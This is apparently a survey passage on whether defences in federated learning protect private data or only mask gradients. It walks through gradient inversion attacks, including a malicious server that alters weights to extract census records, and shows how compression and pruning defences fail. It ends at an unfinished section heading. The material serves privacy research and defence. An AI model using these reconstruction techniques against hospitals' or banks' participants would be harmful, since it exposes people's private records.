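# Do gradient-based defences in federated learning give real security or only gradient masking?

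## Federated learning, its attackers and the three meanings of masking

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from several owners without requiring them to hand it over. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results and sends back an improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that are poorly suited to uploading. Hospitals and banks have since adopted it for records that they are often not allowed to share.

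Each round, an owner sends an update, which is either a gradient or the change in the model's weights after local training. A gradient is a list of numbers giving how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight. Keeping the data with its owner is not enough to make the system secure. Someone who analyses an update may be able to reconstruct the records used to compute it, and someone who sends a dishonest update may spoil the model for everybody. Researchers have responded to both dangers with defences that clip, prune, add noise to or encrypt the updates, or discard those that look unusual. The dispute is whether such defences remove the danger or only defeat the particular attack their designers tested.

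### One round of training

A round of federated averaging, the standard algorithm, begins when the server sends the current weights w to the participants. Participant k holds nₖ of the n training examples. It starts from w and runs ordinary gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the error on that batch, moves the weights a short way against the gradient, and repeats. It ends up with weights wₖ of its own. The server then forms the new shared model as a weighted average over the participants,

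w′ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₖ

so a hospital with a fifth of the examples has a fifth of the weight in the result. The next round starts from w′.

The number of local steps in a round is E·nₖ/B, where E is the number of passes over the local data and B the batch size. A hospital with 5,000 scans that makes five passes in batches of 50 takes 500 steps before it sends anything. At the other extreme it takes one step per round, using all its data at once, which McMahan and colleagues call FederatedSGD. Then wₖ = w − η·gₖ, where gₖ is the gradient over the participant's whole dataset and η is the step size, and averaging the weights comes to the same thing as averaging the gradients:

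w′ = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · gₖ

For anyone trying to read data out of an update, the number of steps matters a good deal. With a single step the server gets gₖ exactly, either directly or (if it knows η) by subtracting wₖ from w and dividing, and gₖ depends only on the private data and on weights that the server itself sent out. After u steps the server gets only a total,

w − wₖ = η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gᵤ)

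in which each gradient comes from a different batch and, from the second step on, from intermediate weights that never left the hospital. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, object that the literature often assumes the one-step case although practical systems send the total, and they argue that reconstruction becomes much harder as the steps add up. This cuts both ways when one judges a defence. A test on exact gradients confronts the defence with a stronger attacker than many deployments would, while a defence that does well after 500 local steps may owe part of its success to the steps.

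### Few participants, unlike data

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device federated learning, which takes place among phones, from cross-silo federated learning, which takes place among institutions. A silo is one organisation's closed store of data. A cross-device system may reach billions of devices, each of which will probably take part in training a given model only once. A cross-silo system typically has between 2 and 100 members, which are almost always available. The server can address each by name, and most take part in every round. They also tend to hold much larger datasets than a phone.

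A single attacker has more influence when there are fewer clients. One dishonest hospital supplies a tenth of an average over ten equal hospitals, while one phone among a thousand supplies only a thousandth. Avent and colleagues warn that an adversary with a single client, perhaps insignificant in the cross-device setting, "could have enormous impact" in the cross-silo one. A cross-silo client can also attack in every round and adjust its attack to how the shared model changes. The members may be business competitors, and since the finished model often goes only to them, each has more to fear from the other members than from the public.

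For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects, from hospitals, banks, research groups and software suppliers. Data protection rules such as the European Union's GDPR and the American health privacy law HIPAA drive much of the interest in federated learning, yet the interviewees consistently named legal privacy requirements as a major obstacle. The interviewers also found little research on how to evaluate a system against such requirements. Organisations rely on contracts and a central coordinator to establish trust. The interviews are evidence of practitioners' concerns rather than of what the law requires, but they suggest why false confidence in a defence would be harmful. An institution may rely on a defence to meet a duty to its patients, and a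 contract with a neighbouring hospital gives no technical protection against an intruder who has taken over that hospital's machines.

Institutions' data also differ. If all the examples were dealt out at random, the data would be IID (independent and identically distributed), and each participant's average error would in expectation equal the error over the whole collection. Real hospitals' data are non-IID because a cancer centre sees more tumours, scanners produce different-looking images, two departments may grade the same image differently, and some hospitals are bigger. During local training, each model therefore moves towards weights that suit its own hospital, and the average of the ten models may lie some distance from the weights that would suit all the hospitals.

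Meaningful real datasets of this kind are hard to obtain, so experimenters usually take a public dataset and divide it unevenly. Suppose there are ten hospitals and 1,000 scans for each of ten diagnoses. For every diagnosis, the experimenter draws ten shares that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole, and divides the scans among the hospitals in those proportions. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) uses this procedure as one of its benchmarks, by default with ten parties that all join every round. One number, α, sets how uneven the shares are. At α = 100, each hospital gets roughly 100 scans of each diagnosis. At α = 0.5, a hospital might have 20 scans of one diagnosis and 300 of another. At α = 0.1, one or two hospitals usually hold most of the scans of a diagnosis, and about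 half the hospitals have almost none. The probability that two randomly chosen scans of the same diagnosis are in the same hospital is (α + 1)/(10α + 1), or about 10% at α = 100, 25% at 0.5 and 55% at 0.1.

Values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 are common in the literature, and *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, describes them as generally producing highly skewed clients. But the same α can mean different things in different papers. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) draw a mix of classes for each client, whereas Li and colleagues divide each class among the clients. Hsu, Qi and Brown also multiply α by the overall share of each class. With ten equally common classes, their α = 0.5 therefore gives the distribution a parameter of 0.05 for each class, compared with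 0.5 in the hospital example. Comparing two defences "at α = 0.5" therefore requires checking which convention each paper follows.

The skew lowers accuracy even without an attacker. Hsu and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. With five clients per round, the accuracy of plain federated averaging fell to around 35% as each client's data approached a single class, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on the pooled data. Adding momentum at the server (a running memory of earlier updates) kept accuracy above 75% in the same setting. Much of the loss therefore came from the algorithm and was not inherent in the data.

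α also controls only one kind of difference, the mix of labels. Li and colleagues found that differences in the appearance of the inputs, or in the sizes of the datasets, mostly did little harm to federated averaging, while one class per participant was the hardest case of all. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) reports that dividing the data along a different axis can change which aggregation method looks best. For defences the worry is more specific: the honest update of a specialised hospital looks unlike the rest, and a server on the lookout for unusual updates may mistake it for an attack.

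### The attackers

Four attackers matter for what follows, and they differ in position as much as in skill.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it can change | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Every version of the model, and every update unless cryptography hides them | Nothing; it follows the protocol and analyses what it receives | The private data behind the updates |
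| Malicious server | The same | The model that it sends to participants | The same data, more of it or in sharper detail |
| Byzantine client | The shared model in every round, plus its own data | Its own update, which may be any list of numbers at all | A worse model, or a backdoor: a chosen answer whenever a trigger is present in the input |
| Participant who misuses the finished model | All the weights of the finished model | The inputs that it later submits to a system running that model | Wrong answers on inputs that look ordinary to a person |

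The last attacker acts after training is over, so it is easy to overlook. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes users of the deployed model among the possible adversaries because they can access the trained model. In federated learning every participant receives the model's weights, so an attacker inside the group can compute which small change to an input will mislead the model, even if it never sent a bad update.

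Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the malicious server. Du and colleagues rank the assumptions behind reconstruction attacks from Level 0, the basic information that any server has, to Level 5, active tampering. They consider Level 5 unrealistic because participants could detect a doctored model. Avent and colleagues treat the malicious server as a standard threat and call strong protection against it a significant open problem. Du and colleagues' position depends on participants inspecting the models they receive. Some hospitals will do so, but others will probably load the model without checking it.

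A defence against one of these attackers may be irrelevant to another. For example, limiting how far a single client can move the model doesn't stop the server from reading that client's update. Attackers can also collude, as when a server works with a participant.

### Three things that go by the name of masking

*Gradient masking* is a term from research on adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a model err. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, use it for defences that, on purpose or by accident, make a model's gradients less useful to an attacker. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but other attacks often still succeed, which creates a "false sense of robustness". In experiments on handwritten digits, they trained one network with heavy noise and a loose limit on the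 size of each gradient. A gradient-following attack on this network stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached full success. The plateau did not appear on a second network architecture with the same settings. They attribute the apparent gain in robustness to masked gradients.

The same thing can happen to an update. An attacker can try to recover the data behind a gradient by guessing the data, computing the guess's gradient, and adjusting the guess until the two gradients match. Some attacks measure the match by the distance between the gradients and others by the angle between them. If a hospital rescales every gradient to length one before sending it, the distance-based attack will search for data whose gradient has length one, and will probably find the wrong data. The angle-based attack is unaffected, because rescaling doesn't change the gradient's direction. Anyone who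 tested only the distance-based attack would report that the defence worked.

*A mask in training or aggregation* is a list of multipliers, one for each weight or each entry of a gradient. A multiplier of 0 drops an entry, 1 keeps it, and a value in between shrinks it. Engineers use these masks to choose which weights to train or send, and class-aware gradient masking, a proposed defence for federated learning, is named after them. *A mask in cryptography* is a random number that a participant adds to its update so that the server cannot read the update. These numbers are designed to cancel when the server adds up all the updates.

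Only the first of the three meanings is a criticism. The other two describe mechanisms, and whether each one protects anything has to be assessed separately. A defence that multiplies gradients by a mask may or may not be gradient masking in the critical sense, and the shared word is not evidence either way.

### What counts as protection

A defence gives genuine protection to the extent that it withstands an attacker who knows how it works, and does so because it has removed information or bounded influence. If a server takes a plain average of updates from ten equally weighted hospitals, one hospital can shift the shared model by any amount it chooses by sending an update ten times that size. If the server first shortens every update to a length of at most C, no hospital can shift the model by more than C/10 in one round, whatever it sends and however well it understands the rule. A defence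 can also remove information by letting the server receive only the sum of the ten updates. The server then cannot distinguish between two sets of updates with the same sum, however it analyses that sum, though the sum may still reveal something.

The phrase "to the extent" matters because a defence can give only partial protection. A shift of C/10 in each round can add up to a large shift over a hundred rounds, and a defence may remove the fine detail of a scan while leaving the diagnosis visible.

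The weakest evidence that a defence works comes from a static test, in which the experimenter runs an existing attack, unchanged, against a defence it was not designed for. If the attack fails, the experimenter cannot tell whether the defence is good or the attack was badly aimed. An adaptive test gives better evidence because someone who knows how the defence works redesigns the attack to get round it, as the attacker in the rescaling example would by switching from distance to angle. (Avent and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction between static and dynamic adversaries, based on whether an attacker can change its settings during training.) A successful adaptive attack refutes the claim of protection it was aimed at, but a failed one supports the defence only as far as the attempt was competent and thorough.

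A proof under stated assumptions ranks highest because it covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it applies only where those assumptions hold, and Avent and colleagues noted that guarantees for defences against Byzantine clients may depend on assumptions that learning problems often fail to meet. For example, a theorem that requires the honest hospitals to have similar data guarantees nothing for a cancer centre and a maternity clinic, so a good adaptive test is more useful to them.

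## How a model update reveals training data

In the simplest case, a server can recover a private record exactly from an update, and it needs nothing more than division. The case arises in a fully connected layer, where each neuron multiplies every number in the input by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant called the bias. For an input x, neuron j computes

aⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ

Let δⱼ stand for how fast the model's error changes as aⱼ changes. Raising the bias slightly raises aⱼ by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is δⱼ. Raising the weight on the first input number slightly raises aⱼ by x₁ times that amount, so the gradient for that weight is δⱼ · x₁, and the same goes for the other weights. Each row of the weight gradient therefore equals the bias gradient times the input:

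∂L/∂wⱼ = δⱼ · x = (∂L/∂bⱼ) · x

Suppose a patient's record consists of the numbers 0.2 and 0.9, and the bias gradient at some neuron is 0.5. The hospital then sends weight gradients of 0.10 and 0.45 for that neuron. The server divides both by 0.5 to recover the record.

The server can recover the input to a fully connected layer by dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient, using any neuron in the layer whose bias gradient is not zero. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that this input is recoverable wherever the layer sits in the network. Networks for tables of numbers often consist only of fully connected layers, so the server gets the record itself. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and end with a fully connected layer. For these networks, the division yields only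 the features that the earlier layers extracted.

When gradients are averaged over several records, the division no longer recovers an individual record. If a second patient has the record (0.8, 0.1) and a bias gradient of 0.3, the averaged bias gradient is 0.4 and the averaged weight gradients are 0.17 and 0.24. Division then gives (0.425, 0.6), a blend of 62.5% of the first patient's record and 37.5% of the second's. The proportions will differ at another neuron.

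The blends still help an attacker. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, point out that the proportions always add up to one, although some may be negative. With two patients, every blend therefore lies on the straight line through the two records, and two different blends are enough to determine that line. With more patients, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the attacker can confine the search to it. If nobody has added noise, the server can usually also work out the batch size by counting the linearly independent rows of the weight gradient.

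An attacker can sometimes recover records exactly even from a batch. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their sum is positive, and a record adds nothing to the gradient of a neuron that outputs zero for it. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the record exactly. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks that exploit this sparsity to recover batches of up to 200 records without any tampering by the server. Those attacks require the number of records in the batch to be smaller than the number of values in each record, which is normal for images and rare for tables.

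### Guessing the data until the gradients match

Convolutional networks call for the guess-and-adjust method outlined earlier, known as gradient matching, which Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced. The attacker holds the shared model and one participant's gradient g. It fills a dummy image x′ and a dummy label y′ with random numbers, feeds them to the model and computes the gradient g′ that they would have produced. It then measures the distance between the two gradients,

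D = ‖g′ − g‖²

The attacker then adjusts x′ and y′ to reduce D, keeping the model's weights fixed instead of updating them as in ordinary training. It repeats the cycle hundreds of times or more, until the dummy gradient nearly equals the real one. By then, the dummy image usually resembles the private image.

Zhu and colleagues recovered small photographs almost pixel for pixel, and sentences nearly word for word from a language model, but under favourable conditions. The method takes the derivative of a gradient, which requires a smooth network, so they replaced the ReLU neurons in their image model with smooth sigmoid ones and removed the strides (the steps by which a convolution skips pixels). The weights were random, as at the start of training. Batches also slowed the attack, because all N! orderings of N images produce the same gradient and the optimiser kept shifting between them.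 Updating one dummy image at a time helped.

Geiping and colleagues changed the measure of distance. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the image. Their loss therefore compares directions only, and adds a term for smoothness:

1 − (g′ · g) / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖) + α · TV(x′)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which equals 1 when they point the same way. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This total is lower for natural photographs than for random speckle, so the term steers the search towards plausible pictures. α sets the weight of this term.

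Geiping and colleagues compared the two losses on small CIFAR-10 images, scoring the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure in decibels where higher is better. On a small, smooth, untrained network, the Euclidean loss scored 46 dB and the cosine loss 18 dB. On a trained ResNet, a standard deep image network, the Euclidean loss scored 7 dB and the cosine loss 14 dB. The better attack thus depended on the network, and an experimenter who tried only the Euclidean attack on a trained ResNet would have concluded that its updates were safe. The team also used the cosine loss to reconstruct recognisable full-resolution photographs from a trained 152-layer ResNet, though objects shifted position and fine detail moved towards what was typical of the class.

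### Labels and prior knowledge

An image is easier to guess once its label is known, and the label is often the easiest thing to recover. A classifier turns its final scores into a probability pᵢ for each class. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure, the gradient at output i is pᵢ − 1 if i is the true class and pᵢ if it is not. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first is correct. The gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the only negative one marks the true diagnosis. In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed that the same signs appear in the last layer's weight gradients when the features feeding that layer are non-negative. Reading the label from these signs gave the right answer every time on three datasets, whereas Zhu and colleagues' method, which estimates the label and image together, recovered the label in 79% to 90% of cases.

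Zhao and colleagues' rule needs the gradient of a single record. For a batch, the same formula gives the last layer's bias gradient for a class as the model's average probability for that class minus the share of records that belong to it. Suppose a model still gives two diagnoses a probability of about 0.5 each. If a batch of ten scans produces a bias gradient of −0.3 for the first diagnosis, about eight of the scans carry it. The server can estimate the average probability because it has the model.

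An attacker may also know what the private data look like in general. A generative model trained on similar pictures turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, so the attacker can search for those numbers instead of the value of every pixel. The results look far better, but some of the detail may come from the generator rather than the update. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested one such attack after replacing the real gradient with random noise. As long as it had the labels, the attack still produced images similar in content to the private ones, so only the class had leaked and the generator had supplied the rest. When they used a generator trained on ImageNet photographs against CIFAR-100, the output did not resemble the private images even in content.

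### Why some updates are harder to invert

Gradient matching gets harder as the number of unknowns grows. One CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 unknown numbers, while an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 has 150,528. For a batch, the total is multiplied by the number of images. Guo and colleagues derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of pixels per image. Doubling the batch therefore raises the bound by about 41%, and doubling both the height and width of the images doubles it. The proof assumes that the attacker's loss has a single minimum. The real loss has many, so the bound is more useful as a guide to the trend, which their experiments confirmed.

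Similar records are also hard to separate. When all four images in a batch shared a label, the gradient of one image was almost parallel to that of the whole batch (a cosine of 0.95), and the PSNR of the reconstructed images fell to 14 dB, from 22 dB with no shared labels. Guo and colleagues say trained models resist reconstruction for the same reason, since training makes the gradients of different images more alike.

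When a hospital takes several local steps, its update is a total of many gradients. To match it, the server has to simulate the whole training run on dummy data, including the step size, the batch size and the number of passes. Geiping and colleagues found that 100 local steps barely affected the reconstruction (19.4 dB, against 19.8 after one step), but all 100 steps used the same single image. Guo and colleagues scored reconstructions by structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. After five passes in batches of 16, they measured 0.53 when the server had the correct training settings, 0.35 when it used wrong guesses, and 0.13 when it treated the total as a single gradient. They conclude that ordinary federated averaging resists the attack by itself. However, their figures show that with the correct settings the reconstruction was no worse after five passes than after one,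 so a good part of the resistance came from the server not having those settings. In a group of hospitals, the server often distributes the training settings itself.

Batch normalisation adds a further obstacle. A layer of this type subtracts the batch's average from each activation and divides by the batch's spread, so the gradient for one scan depends on the other scans in the batch. The layer also keeps running statistics for use after training, typically updated as

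new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch average

Early attacks computed dummy gradients with fixed normalisation statistics. If the hospital had used the actual batch's statistics instead, even the correct image would have produced the wrong gradient, so the search could not find it by matching gradients. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, showed that this defeated Geiping and colleagues' static attack. They then built an adaptive version that succeeded by tracking the statistics and adding a loss term that penalised dummy images whose statistics differed from those the client sent.

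They tested the repaired attack on a simulated cross-silo group sharing a chest X-ray classifier. Eight clients held between 8 and 512 images each and trained in batches of four or eight. A ninth held a single image. The attack started from an average X-ray computed from public data, and they counted a leak only when a reconstruction resembled the original more closely than that average did. In tests with varying amounts of noise on the updates, only the ninth client's image leaked. Reconstructions of that image improved in later rounds, whereas Guo and colleagues found that trained models are harder to invert. The attacks used different starting images and made different use of batch statistics, so neither result is enough to establish how risk changes during training.

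Nine-tenths of each statistic that Hatamizadeh and colleagues used came from the server's previous model, and only one-tenth from the client's batch. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) solved the formula for the batch average. If the old average was 2.0 and the new one is 2.3, the old one contributed 1.8, so the batch average was (2.3 − 1.8)/0.1 = 5.0. This made the attack stronger without requiring more information. Even so, modern image classifiers in their standard configurations mostly resisted it, even with one image per batch, as did three object detectors. One detector, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when clients trained with fixed statistics.

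Valadi and colleagues checked that the resistance was real. They measured the attack's loss along the straight path from random noise to the true image, and tested at each step whether moving towards the true image lowered the loss more than moving in random directions. If it does not, a better optimiser following the same loss is unlikely to help. For YOLOv8-nano, the loss varied along the path by only about one part in ten billion, so attacks in single-precision arithmetic could not detect the variation and failed, although the model was vulnerable. Their conclusion covers images, an honest-but-curious server and attackers without a generative model. It is less informative about a Swedish project they describe, in which two healthcare providers trained a model on tables of patient data to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority judged that the model weights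 might expose patients through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project.

### Comparing the families of attack

Guo and colleagues sorted the attacks into three families and tested representative attacks from each, mostly against an 18-layer ResNet, using 64 images from each of four datasets.

| Family | What the attacker needs | What it recovers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
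| Optimisation (gradient matching) | The update and the shared model | An approximation of the original | Large batches, high resolution, repeated labels, several local steps |
| Generation | Depending on the method, a trained generator, similar data or a network with sigmoid neurons | A look-alike of the right class, or an approximation of the original | The extra requirements |
| Analysis (division and its extensions) | A server that alters the model | Often an exact copy | Participants who inspect the model |

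They judge optimisation the most practical family, though a weak one, and the other two impractical. This agrees with Du and colleagues' survey, which also found attacks much weaker under realistic conditions. Both rely on the same assumption about the third family, that participants inspect the models they receive. The classification ties exact recovery to a malicious server, but the sparsity attacks that Diana and colleagues describe recover moderate batches exactly with an honest-but-curious server.

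### Checking a reconstruction without the original

Experimenters score an attack by comparing its output with the private data, which a real attacker cannot do. A person can often recognise a reconstructed face, but a table row with an age of 43 and an income of 61,000 looks plausible even if it mixes two people's data. Diana and colleagues devised an attack that certifies its own results. It requires a malicious server that changes the weights it sends out but not the architecture, and clients that use those weights without checking them.

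The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Each neuron then switches on for records beyond its own threshold along the same direction, so the thresholds cut the data into slices. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds switch on for the same records, except those in the slice between the thresholds. After rescaling, the server subtracts one neuron's gradient from the other's, leaving a weighted sum of the records in that slice. If the result is zero, the slice is empty.

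To find out whether a slice holds one record or several, the server divides it more finely in the next round and randomly changes the last layer, which changes the weights in the sums. Suppose the slice holds the two patients from before, (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1), and their sum with weights 1 and 1 was (1.0, 1.0). The new weights are 2 and 1. If the finer division has separated the patients, the server sees (0.4, 1.8) and (0.8, 0.1), and half the first plus the whole of the second gives (1.0, 1.0). If they are still together, it sees only (1.2, 1.9), and no multiple of that equals (1.0, 1.0). In general, the server checks whether some combination of the new sums equals the old one. Diana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, such a combination exists only when every record is alone in its slice. The proof assumes, among other things, that no record in the original slice is a combination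 of the others. The server can then recover each record by dividing its weighted sum by the matching difference in bias gradients, as in the one-patient case.

The main experiment targeted a client with 2,048 census records and a fully connected network. The attack recovered all the records within 11 rounds and verified them by the twelfth. An earlier attack of the same type needed 20 rounds, even with ideal settings. After four rounds, that earlier attack had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones and no way to tell them apart. The main experiment assumed that the client took one gradient step per round over all its data, and the method works only on fully connected networks. Under those conditions, a large batch gave no protection, and a hospital that joins every round gives the server more than enough rounds to recover its records.

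### Membership, properties and silos with few classes

An update can do harm without revealing a whole record. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data come from a cancer clinic, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Property inference determines whether the data have a certain characteristic, such as whether a person in a face-recognition dataset wears a hat. The characteristic may be unrelated to the model's task. Zhu and colleagues describe earlier work that did both by training a classifier on gradients. They also mention a leak that requires no training. In a language model, the layer that stores word meanings receives gradients only for words in the batch, so the server can list those words, though not their order.

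A silo with few classes reveals more at this level. If a clinic's batch contains a single diagnosis, the last layer's bias gradient is negative for that diagnosis and positive for all the others, so the server learns the diagnosis of every patient in the batch. Anyone who can also establish that a given person was in the data then knows that person's diagnosis. Knowing the labels also helps attacks that use a generator, since the label mattered most in Guo and colleagues' test with random noise. A typical image of a class can itself be revealing when the members of the class look alike, most obviously in face recognition, where a class is one person.

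Images that share a label are also harder to separate from one another, as the batch with four shared labels showed. An experimenter who judges a silo's risk by pixel similarity alone may therefore rate the single-diagnosis clinic as safer, even though its update reveals the diagnosis of every patient in the batch.

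## Compressing, pruning or perturbing updates

A hospital can try to protect its data by altering the update before sending it. Many participants already compress their updates to save bandwidth, because a model with 11 million weights produces 11 million numbers every round, and the server can usually train almost as well on approximate values. Early work on gradient matching, including Zhu and colleagues' own paper, suggested that compression also stops the attack. Later attacks recovered data from compressed updates, though researchers still disagree about how often that would happen in practice.

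### What the operations do

Suppose that a very small model has a gradient with five entries, (0.60, −0.05, 0.14, −0.36, 0.02).

| Operation | Rule | What the server might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Sign compression | Keep only the sign of each entry | (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) |
| Few-bit quantisation | Round each entry to one of a few evenly spaced levels | (0.6, 0, 0.2, −0.4, 0) |
| Top-k pruning | Keep the k largest entries, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero (here k = 2) | (0.60, 0, 0, −0.36, 0) |
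| Random zeroing | Set each entry to zero with a fixed probability, whatever its size | (0, −0.05, 0.14, 0, 0.02) |
| Ad hoc noise | Add a separate random number to each entry | (0.52, 0.06, 0.11, −0.41, −0.08) |

The quantisation row has seven levels, from −0.6 to 0.6 in steps of 0.2, so each entry fits into three bits instead of the usual 32. A common variant, QSGD, rounds at random. It turns 0.14 into 0.2 with probability 0.7 and into 0 with probability 0.3, so the result is still 0.14 on average. Noise is ad hoc when the experimenter picks an amount that seems to work. Differential privacy also uses noise, but with a proven bound.

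Two other methods disturb the representation, which is the list of features that a network computes from an image before classifying it. Soteria protects one fully connected layer. The client looks for a changed representation r′ that solves

maximise ‖X − X′‖ subject to ‖r − r′‖₀ ≤ ρ

where X is the private image, X′ is the image that r′ would lead back to, and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that differ. In other words, it changes a few features, choosing those that matter most to the picture. The effect is to prune part of that one layer's gradient. The gradients of all the other layers go out unaltered.

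PRECODE inserts a block between two layers of the network. The first half of the block turns its input into the mean and spread of a normal distribution. The client then draws random numbers from that distribution, and the second half passes them on. Because the random numbers affect everything computed afterwards, they also disturb the gradients of the other layers.

### An update scaled down to a tenth

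Multiplying every gradient by 0.1 is an even simpler example of gradient masking, and it loses no information. The patient with the record (0.2, 0.9) produced a bias gradient of 0.5 and weight gradients of 0.10 and 0.45, so the hospital would send 0.05, 0.010 and 0.045. The server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient as before, and 0.010/0.05 and 0.045/0.05 still give 0.2 and 0.9.

An attacker who uses gradient matching with the ordinary distance does much worse. Suppose the neuron estimates the probability of a disease that this patient does not have, using weights of −5 and 1 and a bias of 0.1. For the true record, the weighted sum is zero, so the probability and the bias gradient are both 0.5. If the attacker guesses the true record, the dummy gradients are 0.5, 0.10 and 0.45, and their squared distance from the scaled update is 0.37. If the attacker guesses (0.8, 0.9), the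 probability falls to 0.047, the dummy gradients are 0.047, 0.038 and 0.043, and the squared distance is only 0.0008. An attack that minimises this distance will therefore strongly favour the wrong record.

As with the gradients rescaled to length one, an attack that compares directions still works, and so does simple division. At least one published defence works in much the same way. *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) describes a method that randomly perturbs each client's learning rate. It points out that this changes the update's length but not its direction, so Geiping and colleagues' cosine attack still works.

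Unlike scaling, compression discards information, so it is harder to dismiss as a defence. Its security depends on whether an attacker can still recover the training data from the information that remains.

### Recovering images from compressed updates

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, designed an attack for compressed updates. They assume an honest-but-curious server with access to public images and to the labels, which it could usually infer.

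The attack first reduces the number of unknowns by searching for a 32 × 32 colour image, which contains 3,072 numbers, instead of the full 128 × 128 image, which contains 49,152. It enlarges the small image each time it computes a dummy gradient. When the search ends, the enlarged image is blurry, so a separate neural network sharpens it. Yue and colleagues trained this network on ImageNet photographs that they had shrunk, blurred and speckled.

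Neither part worked well alone. Without the sharpening network, the images after 100 search steps were distorted, though some of their structure was visible. Without the small-image search, they were unrecognisable even after 20,000 steps. Using both parts together improved the LPIPS score from 0.7 to 0.2. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by the responses they cause in a neural network. Identical images score 0, and a lower score means the images are more alike.

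The client held 16 images and trained for five local epochs. As local training is described, every step uses all the client's images, so this amounts to five steps on one batch. Geiping and colleagues' attack failed in this setting even on unaltered updates. A hospital that quantised its updates and then tested them with that attack would have seen it fail and might have credited the quantisation.

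The new attack recovered images that closely resembled the originals from updates rounded to three bits, by either the nearest-level or the random method, and from updates in which top-k pruning had removed 95% of the entries. A count of equations and unknowns suggests how this is possible. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so 5% of its gradient is about 550,000 numbers, while 16 full-size images contain 786,432. There are fewer known numbers than unknown pixels. The 16 small images contain only 49,152 unknowns, so the pruned gradient has plenty of numbers left to determine them. (The compression results that Yue and colleagues present are for LeNet, a much smaller network.)

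They fed the quantised and pruned updates into the ordinary matching loss, as if the client had sent exact gradients. Sign compression required a different loss. An attacker might naturally apply the sign function to its dummy gradient g′ and compare the result with the signs it received. But a small change to the dummy image usually changes no signs at all, so the loss is flat almost everywhere and the search has no direction to follow. Yue and colleagues replaced the sign function on the attacker's side with tanh, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1:

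‖tanh(g′) − sign(g)‖²

The search could then proceed. Its reconstructions had weak contrast because signs contain no information about magnitude, but a standard contrast adjustment revealed the main objects and the structure of the background. The average structural similarity was only 0.37, partly because the colours had shifted, so that score alone would have understated the leak.

The attack also defeated PRECODE, and Soteria at its strongest recommended setting, which prunes 80% of the protected layer. In both cases the reconstructions were close to the originals apart from some artefacts.

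The results have limits. In a batch of 128, the 16 best reconstructions conveyed meaningful content, but the 16 worst were almost unrecognisable. Yue and colleagues had also removed batch normalisation from the networks. The sharpening network was trained on ImageNet, the same collection that supplied the private images. A server attacking chest X-rays would need a sharpening network suited to X-rays. That is a modest obstacle where large public collections exist, but a more serious one for rare kinds of scan.

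A variant of the attack replaces the sharpening network with a generative model and searches for a realistic picture that resembles the blurry one. To judge the results, Yue and colleagues had a classifier list the contents of each picture (objects, colours, season) and measured how far the lists overlapped. For a photograph of a robin, the variant lowered the PSNR from 20.8 to 15.3 dB but raised the overlap from 0.25, about the average for an arbitrary picture of the same class, to 0.60. The variant's copy was therefore less accurate but revealed more about what was in the photograph. The variant failed on crowded scenes, and its reconstructed faces did not reveal who the people were.

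### Applying the defence to the guess

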